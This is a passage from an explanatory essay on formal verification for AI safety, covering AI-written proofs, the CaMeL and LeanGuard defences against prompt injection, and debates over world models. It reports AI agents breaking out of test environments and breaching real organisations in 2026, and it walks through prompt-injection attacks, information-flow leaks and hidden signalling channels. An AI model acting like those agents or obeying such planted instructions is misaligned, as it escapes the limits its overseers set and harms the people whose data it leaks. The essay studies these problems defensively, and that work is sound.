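People don't have to trust most of the specifications the agents write for individual functions. If an agent gets one wrong in a way that conflicts with another part of the kernel, the parts no longer combine into the main theorem, and Rocq rejects the proof. People still need to examine the main theorem itself. The researchers also watch how long the proofs take to check, because slow checking delays every later change.

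A smaller project gives a clearer idea of the time saved. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, reports that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. A borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to memory. With Claude's help, Sergey produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, work that was estimated to take five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

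In the most ambitious project so far, Google DeepMind published proofs in November 2026 about libsignal, the code library that encrypts messages in the app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents in the company's system, AlphaProof Code, first described in Lean how the processor's instructions and memory behave. They then wrote 1.2 million lines about the security of the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program, instruction by instruction, does what its specification requires. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct, as the original seL4 proof did.

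The work took four weeks, and DeepMind says expert teams have historically needed years for such a task. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed every specification and that the agents flagged about 1 percent of the material for a second look. The researchers also put two long-corrected bugs back into the code, and the system proved both altered versions insecure. This is reassuring because a specification that was too weak might have allowed the bugs.

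The proofs show, among other things, that outsiders can't read messages and that a temporary theft of keys does limited damage. They cover conversations between two people, but not group chats or use on several devices, and they assume that certain basic cryptographic functions are secure, as Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* points out. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. That is a tiny fraction of the whole, but three times as long as all the C code in seL4.

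DeepMind benefited from earlier verification of parts of Signal, and Google declined to say what the project cost. It is too early to say that proof has become cheap, although it clearly takes far less of the experts' time. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said the method is still far from covering all the world's software (quoted in Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado*, 2026).

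Other companies are verifying cryptography too. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs about new algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Cryptography suits verification well because published standards state what the code should compute. Proofs are also useful because programmers rearrange the code for speed until it hardly resembles the standard, which makes bugs easy to miss.

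### What mathematics shows about proof-writing

Lean checks theorems about prime numbers and theorems about programs in the same way, so results in mathematics give some idea of how much formal proof AI systems can now write. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Earlier that year, it had published ten results with Lean proofs, in fields from sphere packing to cryptography. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* relays reports that the computing for all ten cost about $2,000, excluding model training and human work.

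Agents from the start-up AxiomMath have translated an online reference work of about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean (UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean FRO ran the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the result.

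No human can read a proof of that length, so people have to trust the checker. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written several versions of its core in different languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

These results leave little doubt that AI systems can write very long proofs, but with software it is harder to state what should be proved. Mathematicians already agree on what the Riemann Hypothesis says, and its formal statement takes only a few lines on top of definitions already in Lean's library. There is no agreed statement of what it means for a messaging app to be secure, and stating it for Signal took thousands of lines. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that software is messier than mathematics and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application. The DeepMind researchers similarly concluded from their own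 work that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they spent most of their effort on specifications.

### Turning a network into code

Sometimes a neural network learns to do a task, but nobody knows how it does it. Tegmark proposes to extract the method from such a network, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct, after which the network can be switched off.

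In his example, he and Ziming Liu trained a small recurrent network to add binary numbers. The network reads its input one step at a time and keeps a few numbers as memory between steps. An automated tool analyzed the trained network and produced a Python program. They translated this program into Dafny and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than any in the training data.

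Extraction is possible here because the network has very little to remember. At each step it reads one digit from each number, a and b, and needs to know only whether there is a carry c from the previous step. However complicated its internal numbers look, they should therefore fall into two groups, one for "carry" and one for "no carry". With two possible values each for a, b and c, the network's behaviour fits in a table of eight rows, and a short formula describes all of them:

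a + b + c = s + 2c′

Here s is the digit to write down and c′ is the next carry. If all three inputs are 1, the total is 3, so the program writes 1 and carries 1.

The proof uses an invariant, just like the program for the largest number. Let A and B be the values of the digits read so far, and S the value of the digits written. After k steps,

A + B = S + c × 2ᵏ

This is true at the start, when everything is zero. The next pair of digits adds (a + b) × 2ᵏ to the left side. Adding the same amount to the old carry on the right gives (a + b + c) × 2ᵏ, which by the formula above equals s × 2ᵏ + c′ × 2ᵏ⁺¹. The first term is the value of the newly written digit and the second is the value of the new carry, so the invariant still holds. After reading both numbers, the program writes the last carry as the final digit, which makes S their sum.

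The proof does not refer to the network, so it holds even if the tool that studied the network is unreliable or the network makes mistakes on very long numbers.

A later paper from Tegmark's group, *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud and colleagues, 2024), tried the method on 62 tasks of this kind and recovered working programs for 32 of them. GPT-4, which wrote its programs directly from examples, solved 30. The extraction method solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't, so looking inside the network sometimes helped. But these were toy tasks, and language models have since become far better at writing code, so it is less clear when extraction is worth the effort.

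Tegmark expects the approach to apply much more widely. In his 2025 talk, he conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be turned into code grows with its intelligence. A cat can't write down any of what it knows, while people can write down a modest part. Comparing two species is weak support for a claim about AI, and how much people can explain of what they know varies greatly by subject. A chess master, for example, can state all the rules but can't fully explain why a position looks dangerous.

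### Tasks without a short program

People already knew a short program for addition, but nobody has found one for recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, despite decades of trying. In a well-known 2012 image recognition contest, the winning neural network's five best guesses left out the right answer in 15 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for the best entry without such a network. The winning network had about 60 million parameters. Researchers have relied on neural networks for image recognition ever since.

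Copying a network into Python does not make it easier to verify. VGG-16, the image classifier from the verification competition, would become a program with 138 million unexplained numbers. Code helps only when a proof can use its structure, as it could use the carry in the addition example. A future AI system might find a well-organised, if very long, program for recognising pedestrians, but there would still be no complete specification to prove it against.

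Tegmark suspects that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and he hopes to move those facts into a database and verify the smaller part of the model that remains. A proof could then show that a program looks up the boiling point of ethanol in the right place, but not that the stored number is correct.

For some tasks, a short program can check an answer even though only a network, or a very long search, can find a good one. Suppose a network draws up the rota for a hospital. A verified program can reject any rota in which a nurse works two shifts at once or a ward has too few staff. The hospital then knows that any rota the program accepts follows these rules, though not whether it is the best one. This doesn't work for image recognition, because a program that could check the label "pedestrian" would have to recognise pedestrians.

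Tegmark illustrates his vision with a brilliant researcher who discovers a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. The researcher writes down the algorithm for others to verify, rather than going on board to steer. This works well for guidance, where the equations come from physics and the destination is a set of coordinates. But if the rocket has to find its docking port with a camera, some of the information it needs may exist only as the parameters of a neural network.

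## Can a general-purpose language-model agent be given formal guarantees?

A short verified program cannot replace a general-purpose agent, because much of the agent's work is reading emails, web pages and documents whose contents nobody can foresee. Nobody can yet prove that the language model inside the agent is honest or harmless, either. Honesty and harmlessness are hard to define formally, and even for a model as small as GPT-2, the proofs so far show little more than that tiny changes to the input leave the predicted next word unchanged.

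A language model only produces text. To send a file or make a payment, it has to write a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software can carry out or block. Engineers can therefore prove limits on which tools an agent may call, with what data and for whom, much as they prove that a runtime safeguard stops a car before it hits a wall.

These limits mainly protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that a model receives the user's request and the text of an email as a single stream, and that nobody knows how to reliably make it follow only the user's instructions. Developers can train models to ignore most hidden instructions, but Willison calls blocking 99 percent of attacks "a failing grade" in security because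 attackers can keep trying until one works.

### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose Priya tells her assistant, "Bob's address is in my latest email. Send him agenda.pdf." The email also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to forward the file to Eve instead. An ordinary agent that reads the email may follow that instruction.

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting such an agent into two models. The planning model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and the reading model sees untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this idea. Its planning model turns Priya's request into a short program:

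```
email   = get_latest_email()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email)
file    = get_file("agenda.pdf")
send_file(file, to=address)
```

1. The planning model writes all four lines before any model reads the email. The hidden instruction therefore can't add a line or change the name of the file.
2. The reading model receives the email and returns an address. The hidden instruction may lead it to return Eve's address instead of Bob's.
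3. The interpreter, the program that runs the plan, tags every value with its origin. The email came from outside, so the address gets the tag "outside" too.
4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a written rule: a file may go only to an address that came from Priya, either in her request or from her address book. This address has the wrong tag, so the interpreter doesn't send the file.

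The result holds whatever the reading model outputs, because the address always gets the same tag. So the rule also blocks the transfer when the reading model correctly returns Bob's address. The assistant can then ask Priya for approval, but people who see many such requests tend to start approving everything. A better plan would look Bob up in the address book.

Both the fixed plan and the tags are necessary. Willison's original design had no tags, so Eve would have received the agenda, a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. Without a fixed plan, the email could lead the model to use a tool that nobody had written a rule for.

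The planning model remains a weak point. If the interpreter treats everything in the plan as coming from Priya, and the planning model makes up Eve's address, the rule wouldn't stop a file from being sent there. A stricter rule that lets files go only to addresses on a fixed list would hold whatever either model outputs. Tags can also record who may read a file, so the salary list doesn't reach a colleague who isn't allowed to see it.

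### How CaMeL performs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging app Slack. In the attacked versions, researchers plant the attacker's instructions in the text the agent reads, then count how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacker succeeds.

The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all these attacks with comparable task performance. Other groups that reran CaMeL got less favourable performance results. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policy checks on and off and the plan fixed in advance in both cases.

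| Model | Policy checks | Ordinary tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The checks stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, though 16 different tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL solved 29 of the full set of 97 tasks and let through none of 629 attacks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 tasks solved with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan broke no rule but didn't do what the user wanted, so a better planning model would probably help.

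In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack that Garby and colleagues studied, the attack fails even without the checks because the attacker needs a tool call that isn't in the plan. But a fixed plan gives no protection if it consists of following whatever instructions a text contains. In two runs where the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, and both attacks succeeded.

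Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a bank balance is secret and this program runs:

```
low  = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

CaMeL tags a variable as secret only if a line that depends on the secret changes that variable. If the balance is above 10,000, the third line changes "low" and tags it. The fourth line then doesn't change "rich", so "rich" stays true and untagged, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, "rich" becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the balance is above 10,000.

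CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Each retry can reveal one more yes-or-no fact about a secret, until the attacker has all of it. CaMeL's developers left a formal proof of their design for later work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, the language used for CaMeL's plans, hinder strong guarantees about information flow.

### From one agent to many

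Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation passes on the tags of the values it uses. They proved in Lean that if two runs differ only in secret data, an outsider has the same probability of seeing any given result in both, apart from what the outsider can infer from whether the program finishes. A similar theorem limits the influence of untrusted data on trusted actions. The theorems cover the interpreter that calls the language model, so they apply to every agent written in LLMbda.

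Their own agent solved 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on, twice as many as CaMeL. One reason is that its planning model can grant exceptions before it sees any outside data, such as allowing payment details from a certain file to be used in a bank transfer. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file and the attacker has replaced the bill. Tracking where data came from can't stop this attack, because the real bill would have come from the same file. Without the exception, the attack fails, but the agent can't pay real bills either.

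Some rules concern a whole series of actions, such as a company's requirement that its security agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't easily express that something must happen later. Before the agent calls any tool, a method by Nikolaou and colleagues translates the agent's plan into a finite set of states and runs a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through those states. If some path leaves a ticket open, the planning model gets that path as feedback and tries again. The method caught all seven faulty plans the team wrote to test it, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The method can't check facts that emerge only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file.

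Guarantees for single agents may also fail when the agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without additional policies. One read job applications from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. A hidden instruction in the database ended up in the coordinator's summary. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

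Every agent had followed its own plan. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of them uses a tool that returns untrusted data. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and uses an interpreter to keep tool results out of the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases against unprotected agents, in 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL, and in none with the remedy.

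Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A rule can refer to the recipient of an email, but it is harder to write a rule about a click at certain coordinates, which may open a menu or delete a folder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. This took an average of 41 tool calls per plan, compared with five in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 percent of an unprotected agent's performance when it had five attempts at each task, but 28 percent when it had one. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but they could choose between its branches. For example, a fake cookie banner got the agent to click on an advertisement, because the plan included closing cookie banners.

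### Checking each action against rules

A fixed plan isn't the only way to limit an agent. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, let the agent read and react freely but check each tool call against rules written in Lean. A call goes ahead only if

(some permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check fails with an error)

The last condition means that missing information never counts as permission. Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule might require a shop's agent to look up an order before changing it, and allow only one change.

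In one example, a hidden note says to the shop's agent that the customer has agreed to put a price difference on a gift card, which belongs to the attacker. LeanGuard ignores the note and checks its own records for a confirmation. It finds none, so it blocks the call and tells the agent to ask the customer.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a tool call only if the rules allow it under a separate mathematical definition of their meaning. An agent therefore can't make any change the rules forbid, provided the records are accurate and every tool call that matters goes through LeanGuard. The theorem does not cover the model's reasoning.

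In tests of LeanGuard with five Qwen models on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden tool calls that changed something, and guarded agents made none. However, a language model that checked the conversations against the companies' full written policies still flagged 6.5 percent of those with guarded agents, compared with 9.7 percent of those with unguarded agents. The checking model makes mistakes, but some violations are to be expected because the Lean rules formalise only the parts of the policies that software can enforce on tool calls.

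### Checking answers, and the translation problem

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service that checks a model's answers rather than its actions. A customer uploads a document, such as an airline's rules on changing tickets. The service translates it into logical rules, which the customer should review. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into logic, and a symbolic engine works out whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS lists three possible verdicts: Valid, Invalid and No Data.

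In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS claims that its own product has "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses and gives "provable assurance" in detecting false ones. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, says the 99 percent applies to "unambiguous translations" into logic, which leaves out the cases where one would expect most of the errors.

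Suppose the airline corrects a misspelt name only if the passenger emails within 24 hours of buying the ticket. In logic, with t for the hours since the purchase:

correction allowed → (request by email) and (t ≤ 24)

On Tuesday at 3 p.m., a passenger writes, "I bought my ticket yesterday morning. Is it too late to correct my name?" The chatbot correctly says yes. If the language model translates "yesterday morning" as t = 24, the engine will validly infer from this false premise that the deadline hasn't passed, and reject the chatbot's answer.

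The same risk arises when a language model translates an agent's instructions into rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), an ordinary program finds syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, but a language model judges whether the rules mean what the instructions meant. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a stricter check. A model translates a requirement into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the meaning has changed, but the check misses an error in the first translation if the later translations preserve it. According to *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), even translations that pass such a check need an independent expert's review before safety-critical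 use.

### Usefulness lost and assurance gained

Agents lose less usefulness when their limits fit the job. In the customer service tests, Sankar and colleagues used 45 rules written for that work to govern 43 tools, and the share of tasks completed fell only from 72.7 to 70.9 percent. In another set of tests, they let agents read data but not change anything. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In the telephone company's part of these tests, where no task required a change, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without the restriction.

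Fixing the plan in advance makes the agent solve fewer tasks, because the planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better models should reduce this loss further, but they can't help when the user wants the agent to do whatever an email asks, because no model can plan those actions before reading the email.

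Benchmarks can understate the assurance gained from a proved limit, which also holds against attacks that nobody has tried yet. None of Peters-Gill and colleagues' 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any protection, so CaMeL couldn't improve its score. But the researchers point out that attackers who adapt their methods have got past every leading model tested.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs protect agents by preventing them "from solving arbitrary tasks". That restriction is clearly worthwhile for an agent that handles refunds, because the company can list in advance what the agent should do. It is much less attractive for an assistant that is supposed to do anything its owner might ask.

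### Outside the guarantee

A check on tool calls can't stop an agent from telling a user to stop taking an essential medicine, because giving that advice requires no tool call. AWS's service could compare the advice with a document, but only on points the document covers.

A series of permitted actions can also do harm. If an agent is allowed to pay up to £100 without approval, it can make 50 payments of £100. A rule on the daily total would prevent this. Both LeanGuard and the model checker can handle rules about sequences, but somebody has to think of each dangerous sequence first. No rule of this kind prevents bad judgement. For example, an agent allowed to delete Priya's old drafts might delete the only copy of the one she needs.

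The rules themselves may also permit more than the people who wrote them intended. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to the rules that control access to cloud systems. On the hardest part, a tool that describes exactly which requests a policy allows raised the share of correct answers from 39 to 93 percent. Language models could not replace the tool because their explanations of policies, though fluent, were not precise enough to rely on.

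Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent can act only through the checked tools. Incidents in 2026 showed that this assumption can fail. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in August. In both cases, the developers had assumed that the boundary would hold but hadn't proved it. Proving that a checker applies its rules correctly would not have helped, because such a proof doesn't cover actions that bypass the checker.

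## How much does a proof about a model say about the world?

Any proof about an AI system's effects starts from a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and can't show that the description is right. If the description leaves something out, the system may have effects that the proof seemed to rule out. Developers faced a similar problem in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments in ways that the developers' understanding of those environments had left out.

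Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump for somebody with diabetes. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a level below 4 millimoles per litre is too low. The world model says that one unit of insulin lowers the level by at most 2. At a level of g, a safeguard therefore allows a dose of u units only if

g − 2u ≥ 4

At a level of 10, the pump may give up to 3 units, and a one-line proof shows that the level can't fall below 4. But exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit lowers the level by 3 after a long run, the same dose takes the patient from 10 to 1, which can be fatal. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the model is wrong, as it was for the car on the wet road.

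### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5, by how much safety each kind would give if it worked.

| Level | The world model | The insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the design | A network trained on other patients' records chooses the doses |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A second network predicts blood sugar after each dose |
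| 2 | Models of cause and effect produced by machine learning, which people test against models from the scientific literature | The system gives enough weight to published accounts of how insulin works |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full | Diabetes specialists check every equation and every range |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics | The limit of 2 per unit follows from the physics of the body |
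| 5 | None, because the requirement holds in every possible world | The pump never sends a command for more than 3 units an hour, whatever its sensors report |

Level 5 ranks highest because no fact about the world can invalidate the guarantee. But because it has no world model, its requirements can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. The pump can be proved to stay within its limit of 3 units an hour, but 3 units may still be far too much for the patient. Proofs about software, such as those for Signal, come close to this level, although they still assume that the processor behaves as described.

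Level 4 is the most ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that today's best physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification could require the system to stay inside those domains. Critics answer that nobody can work out even how water freezes under pressure from the basic laws without measurements to guide the approximations. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect the computation to be immense, and they concede that perfect physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells.

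For the pump, Level 3 is probably the best achievable. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help, for instance with language models writing programs that describe the environment. However, learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

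### How model errors add up

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model has to be right at every step, so the probabilities multiply. If ε is the chance that it is wrong at each step, the probability that it is right for 1,000 steps is about 0.37 when ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 when ε is 0.000001. A pump that sets a dose every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability for a year is only 0.90, and raising it to 0.99 requires an ε of about one in ten million.

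Multiplying the success probabilities of each step is valid only if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is the overall chance of an error at each step, the chance of getting all n steps right is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001.

In other ways the formula overstates the risk. A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm, and many errors aren't spread evenly over time. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a condition that makes the model wrong from the first dose, and the model is always right for everybody else. A randomly chosen patient is then safe with probability 0.999, however many doses the pump gives, though patients with the condition are still at risk.

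An engineer can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with measurements, but the estimate applies only to conditions like those measured, and an adversary can choose different ones. In the world model for the earlier door lock example, the bolt moves only when the software sends a signal. A manufacturer might watch a million ordinary visits and never see the bolt move by itself. But if a strong magnet can move the bolt, a burglar who knows this can make the model wrong every time. An estimate of ε based on those visits would miss this, because none of the visitors brought a magnet.

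An AI system that searches through many plans can have a similar effect without any hostile intent, because Goodhart's law applies to world models as well as to proxies.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier but doesn't by itself reduce the risk. Five hundred guarantees of two steps each, with an ε of 0.001 per step, combine to a guarantee of about 0.37. The time limit helps if somebody uses the pauses to check the model against what has happened and correct it.

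### The argument from the Mars lander

The most detailed criticism of guaranteed safe AI has four premises:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.
2. The gravest threats from AI are too complex to model.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could collect the data about the present state of the world that it would need.
4. AI won't make modelling much easier until AI itself has become too dangerous.

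The critics conclude that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term.

Their main example is Perseverance, the rover NASA landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers checked the design of its landing computer with PropCheck, a verification tool that explores every state a design can reach. According to a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, this ruled out bugs in the design but guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. A defective transistor could still have caused a failure. The critics add that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

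Defenders accept that a guarantee concerns a model, but reply that a model can be true without being exact. The post gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45. An engineer could likewise change the pump's model to assume that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 4. At a level of 10, the dose limit would then be 1.5 units, and the runner would end up at 5.5 instead of 1. The drawback is that the pump would give everybody smaller doses.

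A model can also be useful without a proof that it is sound. The post describes a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber. The simulation used three imaginary springs instead, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has proved a limit on their error. Dalrymple and colleagues mention bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. That is an impressive record for imperfect models, though the critics are right that engineers' figures for bridges are only estimates.

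In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind could be both feasible and informative. The reader also thought that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system during operation. This second objection is mistaken because the guarantee holds only while the model fits the world, and monitoring can sometimes reveal that it no longer does.

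The first premise is therefore true of every system, but it is a much smaller problem for narrow ones. Their designers can widen the margins and often change the surroundings too. Johnson and Butler wrote in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft computers is practical only if engineers design the system for it. The same goes for a workplace. A fence that keeps people away from warehouse robots makes a simple model true, so engineers don't need a complicated one. A general-purpose agent with internet access has no such fence, and its surroundings include other people's software and anyone who reads its messages.

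### Threats too complex to model

The critics support their second premise with examples such as new viruses and misinformation. Nobody can simulate a new virus's effects on a whole human body. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anybody, the developer would need to know whether the user will post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Otherwise the developer wouldn't know whose minds to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

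Dalrymple and colleagues agree that people are hard to model. They note that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the model include a set of possible human behaviours, as with the burglar at the keypad, and that the proof hold for all of them.

A proof that covers a wide range of meals can force the pump to give too little insulin. Suppose that every 10 grams of carbohydrate raise blood sugar by 2, and that the patient may eat between 0 and 60 grams. At a level of 8, a dose that is safe in every case has to allow for a patient who eats nothing, so the limit is 2 units. If the patient then eats 60 grams, the level rises by 12 and the insulin lowers it by only 4, so the patient avoids low blood sugar but is poorly treated, with a level of 16. Many real pumps avoid this by having patients announce their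 meals, which replaces the wide range with an assumption that people eat what they said they would.

For conversation, the set would have to include every way a person might react to a sentence. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, and what share of valuable work AI systems could do if they were limited to tasks that people can verify. The post largely agrees. It recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas that science understands well, and says it isn't promising for chatbots.

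The post also describes a way to limit an AI system's influence on people without modelling them. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then choose only between giving that answer and refusing, so it can pass on at most one bit of information of its own choosing. If a task had 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice among them could carry ten bits, enough for a short hidden signal. The method could work for finding the cheapest timetable for a set of power stations, given a rule for breaking ties, but not for writing a letter of condolence, which has no single correct answer.

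Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that AI systems are most worrying if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. That is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but people might not be able to read them. Proving a system safe is also harder than causing harm, because the proof has to cover everything the system might do, while a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works.

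The second premise is wrong for a lift, a power station or a collision avoidance system, where harm takes a few known forms. It seems right for agents that work mainly through language. But the defenders exclude chatbots, so the two sides disagree less here than they appear to.

### Missing data about the present

To predict the future exactly, a model needs exact information about the present. The critics cite a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that Google researchers completed in 2024. The map shows 57,000 cells and 150 million connections and takes up 1.4 petabytes. One of its makers doesn't expect a map of a complete brain for decades.

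A proof often needs much less than that. Defenders give the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction or outside pushes, its total energy E never changes. If the spring has stiffness k, the weight can never move further from its resting point than

√(2E/k)

If the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is known to be at most 1 joule, the limit is 10 centimetres at all times. Nobody has to measure the weight's position or speed.

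The pump also needs only the current blood sugar and an upper limit on insulin's effect. So the third premise is mostly false for narrow systems, although even that limit has to come from measurements, and somebody must choose which patients to measure. For general-purpose agents, the lack of data matters less than the lack of scientific laws. Nobody knows of a quantity that stays constant in a conversation as energy does in a spring, so it isn't clear what to measure.

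### AI as a modelling assistant

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped AI would soon automate writing proofs, but they conceded that turning all of one's intuitive knowledge into formal models might take human-level AI. The critics add that scientists have already put millions of working hours into models of physics and biology. In their view, even many AI systems as good as human experts might not finish the work, and superintelligence would come too late to help make AI safe.

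*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that much weaker AI systems will help people build models. An AI assistant could draft part of a model, suggest changes or point out surprising consequences that reveal a mistake, much as coding assistants already help programmers. The post warns against automating the whole process, because a faulty or scheming AI could then build errors into the model. It says people should be able to audit the result.

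Later events support the defenders where engineers built the thing being modelled. The AI agents that wrote the Signal proofs also modelled the processor, which comes with a manual. No manual describes a patient's body in that way, so finding out how insulin affects thousands of different people takes trials, which run for months however fast an AI system can reason about the results. The fourth premise has therefore failed for narrow systems made of software and well-documented hardware. Nothing comparable has yet refuted it for models of human bodies and societies, which an agent with broad powers would need.

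### Measuring the risk instead

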